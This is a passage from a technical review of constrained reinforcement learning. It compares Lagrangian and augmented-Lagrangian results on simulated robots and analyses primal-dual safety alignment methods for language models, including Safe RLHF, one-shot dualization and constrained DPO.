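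A duality gap in the network's policy class could cause such a bend, but the bend does not prove that a gap exists. Exact maximization at fixed multipliers would find only points on the outer, concave edge, so a bend suggests that training missed the best policy at some multipliers. Smoothing and averaging across runs could also create one. Preliminary tests with another algorithm, soft actor-critic, produced curves of a different shape. The true curve depends only on the environment and the permitted policies, so the plots must also reflect how well each algorithm learns.

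The cause of a breach is just as hard to identify in a single setting. On the PointGoal1 navigation task with a limit of 25, the average cost was 25.48 with the fixed multiplier, 25.52 with the basic update and 30.84 with PI control. The first two exceed the limit by about 2 percent, which could come from noise, unfinished training or a poor policy class. None of these figures measures the duality gap or ε_bias, and the good results elsewhere do not show that either is small. Spoor and colleagues recommend testing every method at several limits per task, because the ranking of the update rules changed with the limit.

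### The augmented Lagrangian on simulated robots

Lu and colleagues tested the final policy more directly in their May 2026 paper on the augmented Lagrangian. They trained three Safety-Gymnasium robots to move forward quickly while keeping a speed-related cost at or below 25 per episode. They ran each method five times, for 10 million steps each, and tested the final policy from each run in 10 separate episodes.

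They combined the augmented Lagrangian with PPO and with a newer policy gradient algorithm called SPMA. The baselines were PPO-Lagrangian and CPO. Each cell gives the average reward, followed by the average cost:

| Method | Ant | Half-cheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPMA, augmented Lagrangian | 3,202 / 22.3 | 2,933 / 24.3 | 1,687 / 18.9 |
| PPO, augmented Lagrangian | 3,043 / 27.4 | 2,934 / 17.9 | 1,644 / 15.1 |
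| PPO-Lagrangian | 3,224 / 20.0 | 3,010 / 17.3 | 1,675 / 18.4 |
| CPO | 3,011 / 13.7 | 2,686 / 31.2 | 1,683 / 28.9 |

PPO-Lagrangian has no guarantee for its final policy, yet its average cost met the limit on all three robots, and it earned the highest reward on two. The SPMA version also met all three limits, with average costs closer to them than PPO-Lagrangian's. The PPO version of the same method exceeded the limit on the ant by 2.4. CPO had the highest average costs on the other two robots.

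The differences between the methods that met the limits are mostly small compared with the uncertainty. For PPO-Lagrangian on the hopper, the 95 percent confidence interval for the cost runs from about 9 to 28, which includes values above the limit. Ten episodes per run is also a small sample. If single-episode costs had a standard deviation of 20, the average of ten would have a standard error of about 6, similar to the margins in the table.

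Lu and colleagues searched over several training settings and kept the policy with the highest reward among those whose cost stayed below a slightly relaxed limit, which makes the results look somewhat better. The table therefore shows how well a method can do after tuning and doesn't measure how often an untuned run is safe. They list only one value for each of CPO's settings, so CPO's weak results may partly reflect a lack of tuning.

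Omnisafe, a software library for constrained reinforcement learning, can divide the objective by a factor that depends on λ, similar to the rescaling that Stooke and colleagues proposed. Lu and colleagues removed this feature from all baselines because it lacks theoretical support, so plain Lagrangian training ran without an aid that many implementations include. They left ReLOAD out of the comparison because no implementation for neural networks was public.

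Spoor and colleagues trained PPO with the basic update on the same three robots with the same limit, so the two studies can be compared:

| Robot | Spoor and colleagues: reward / cost | Lu and colleagues: reward / cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,387 / 27.8 | 3,224 / 20.0 |
| Half-cheetah | 2,746 / 22.3 | 3,010 / 17.3 |
| Hopper | 1,683 / 24.5 | 1,675 / 18.4 |

The ant trained with PPO-Lagrangian exceeded its limit in one study and met it in the other. The first study trained for longer, rescaled gradients and averaged results over the end of training. The second used selected settings and tested the final policy separately. Any of these differences could explain the opposite results, so whether PPO-Lagrangian meets its limit can depend on how the experiment is run.

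The augmented Lagrangian runs also departed from the method in the theorem. The theorem requires more policy steps before each successive multiplier update, but the experiments always used 10 rounds of policy updates. The theorem also ties the multiplier's step size to the penalty weight β, but in the experiments it was tuned separately. The good results therefore support the augmented Lagrangian as a practical method but do not test the theorem's rate.

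*How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) applies an augmented Lagrangian to diffusion policies, which produce an action by removing noise from a random starting point in several steps. Unlike a single Gaussian, these policies can represent several separate good actions. The paper reports that existing primal-dual methods that reuse old experience often oscillate, and that its own method met the cost limits on all the tasks tested.

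The paper interprets this as a sign that training reached a saddle point, but an overly cautious policy would also meet the limits. A saddle point requires the multiplier to be zero wherever the cost is below the limit. The paper attributes the instability of primal-dual methods to the nonconvexity of the Lagrangian. Nonconvexity may make training harder, but it cannot be the only cause of the instability, because the two-option problem oscillates even though its Lagrangian is linear in each variable.

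### Language models as a one-step problem

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model after its initial training so that people prefer its responses, using a reward model that predicts human judgments. Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, treats safety as a separate expected cost with a limit and updates the language model and a multiplier in turn. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes Safe RLHF as representative of this approach. Safe RLHF yields the final network from this loop, and the theorems about averaged policies do not apply to that network.

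If the whole response counts as one action, training a language model is a one-step problem. The prompt x is the state, the response y is the action, and there is no discounting. The usual objective also penalizes the KL divergence between the new model π and a reference model π_ref, normally the model before this stage of training. With a constraint, the task is to maximize

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)  subject to  E[c(x, y)] ≤ b

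where KL is an average over prompts and β > 0 is the weight of the penalty (not the penalty weight of the augmented Lagrangian). For every multiplier, exactly one distribution over responses maximizes the Lagrangian:

π_λ(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp((r(x, y) − λc(x, y))/β)

The KL penalty therefore ensures that the optimal multiplier determines the optimal policy, as the entropy bonus does in regularized methods. Unlike the entropy bonus, it introduces no bias, because developers want the new model to stay close to the reference, which makes the penalty part of the original problem.

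### One-shot dualization

Huang and colleagues use this structure in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (2024). They prove that there is no duality gap when all distributions over responses are available, and derive an explicit formula for the dual function. With one cost limit, it is

D(λ) = λb + β E_x[ ln E_ref[ exp((r(x, y) − λc(x, y))/β) ] ]

The inner average is over responses from the reference model, so one can estimate D for any λ from a fixed set of these responses, without training a new language model each time. The method first finds the multiplier that minimizes D, then trains the language model once with that multiplier. This produces a single model, and because the multiplier stays fixed during training, it cannot cause the model to oscillate.

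In the two-option problem with a reference model that picks A half the time, D is the smooth dual function of the entropy-regularized problem, apart from a constant. Huang and colleagues prove that D has the same properties in general: it is convex, its slope changes at a limited rate, and it has positive curvature near the optimal multiplier. D is therefore much easier to minimize than the dual function of the original two-option problem, which has a corner.

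Estimating D can still be difficult when β is small. If β = 0.1, a response with a reward 1 higher than the rest counts about 22,000 times as much as each of the others in the inner average. If the reference model produced such a response once in 10,000 attempts, that response would contribute more than twice as much as all the others together, but a sample of 1,000 responses would miss it about 90 percent of the time. In those cases, the multiplier would be estimated from the wrong balance of responses.

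The second stage also has to find π_λ, which a network may not represent or learn exactly. For this problem, the shortfall is easy to calculate. Substituting the formula for π_λ into the Lagrangian shows that for any model π,

L(π, λ) = D(λ) − β KL(π ‖ π_λ)

A model whose Lagrangian is within e of the maximum therefore has a KL divergence of at most e/β from the ideal one. If costs lie between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality, a standard bound on differences between probabilities, limits the error in expected cost to

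√(e / (2β))

No such bound exists without the KL penalty, because even an exact maximizer of the Lagrangian can then break the limit.

Because of the square root in the bound, a small training error can allow a much larger constraint violation. With β = 0.1 and e = 0.001, the cost could exceed the limit by about 0.07. The two-option problem shows that violations of this size can occur. With the same β, the policy that picks A with probability 0.6 is 0.002 below the maximum at λ = 1, but its cost exceeds the limit by 0.1. A language model can therefore come close to maximizing its training objective and still violate its safety constraint.

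### Updating the multiplier for a language model

Iterative methods retrain the model as the multiplier changes. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* describes a 2025 dual descent method that alternates between maximizing the Lagrangian over the language model's parameters and updating the multiplier. The analysis covers networks instead of assuming that the model can represent every distribution. It bounds the errors in the objective and the constraints at nearly optimal multipliers, and concludes that training can find an optimal constrained model up to a gap due to parameterization. The experiments use PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset of human judgments about helpfulness and safety.

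The KL formula explains this gap. If the network can represent only some models, the best one for a given λ falls short of D(λ) by β times its KL divergence from π_λ. This lowers the dual function by an amount that may vary with λ, so the best multiplier for the network may differ from the one that would be best if every distribution were allowed. The final model then has two errors, one from approximating π_λ and one from using a different λ. Both shrink as the network comes closer to representing the ideal models.

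This resembles the result of Elenter and colleagues for supervised learning. The KL penalty provides curvature similar to what their proof requires. Robot control without regularization lacks this curvature, so a guarantee for language models does not apply to the robots in Safety-Gymnasium.

Another group of methods avoids reinforcement learning. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on pairs of responses in which people preferred one to the other, without a separate reward model. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) combines it with a multiplier. The method first trains a model π_r on reward preferences alone and then uses it as a source of information about reward. This is possible because the formula for π_λ implies that

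c(x, y₁) − c(x, y₂) = (β/λ) · [ ln(π_r(y₁ | x)/π_λ(y₁ | x)) − ln(π_r(y₂ | x)/π_λ(y₂ | x)) ]

for any two responses y₁ and y₂ and λ > 0. The difference in their costs depends only on how the constrained model changes their probabilities relative to π_r. Human judgments about which response is more harmful can therefore guide the constrained model, while π_r takes care of the reward.

The paper bounds both the shortfall in the objective and the constraint violation, and claims state-of-the-art results in its experiments. It leaves extending the theory to parameterized policies for future work, because they may make the constrained problem nonconvex. Its analysis therefore does not cover the restricted class of models that a network can represent, whereas the analysis of the 2025 dual descent method does.

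Some methods skip the multiplier updates and compare models trained at several fixed multipliers. With a KL penalty, this is reasonable because each multiplier has a single optimal model, and a developer can measure each trained model against the constraints before choosing one. The number of training runs grows quickly with the number of constraints. Trying every combination of ten values for each of three multipliers, for example, requires 1,000 runs.

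According to the paper on optimistic alignment, it was still an open question in February 2026 how to design iterative primal-dual updates for language models with a provable guarantee for the last iterate. The paper proposes optimistic updates, which Moskovitz and colleagues and Ding and colleagues had used for constrained MDPs. In October 2026, Lu and colleagues proved a guarantee for the final policy of a method that can take a single policy step per multiplier update, which their augmented Lagrangian method cannot. The proof covers tabular and log-linear policies, but not the networks in language models.

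Even a model that meets its limit exactly does so only on average over prompts, and the cost function usually comes from a learned model. If a harmful response has a cost of 1 and the limit is 0.01, the model could answer every prompt on one dangerous topic harmfully, as long as that topic makes up at most 1 percent of prompts and all other responses are harmless. The average cost also rises if the topic is more common in users' prompts than in the training prompts. A safety test therefore has to measure harmful responses by topic, using judgments that do not come from the cost model used in training.
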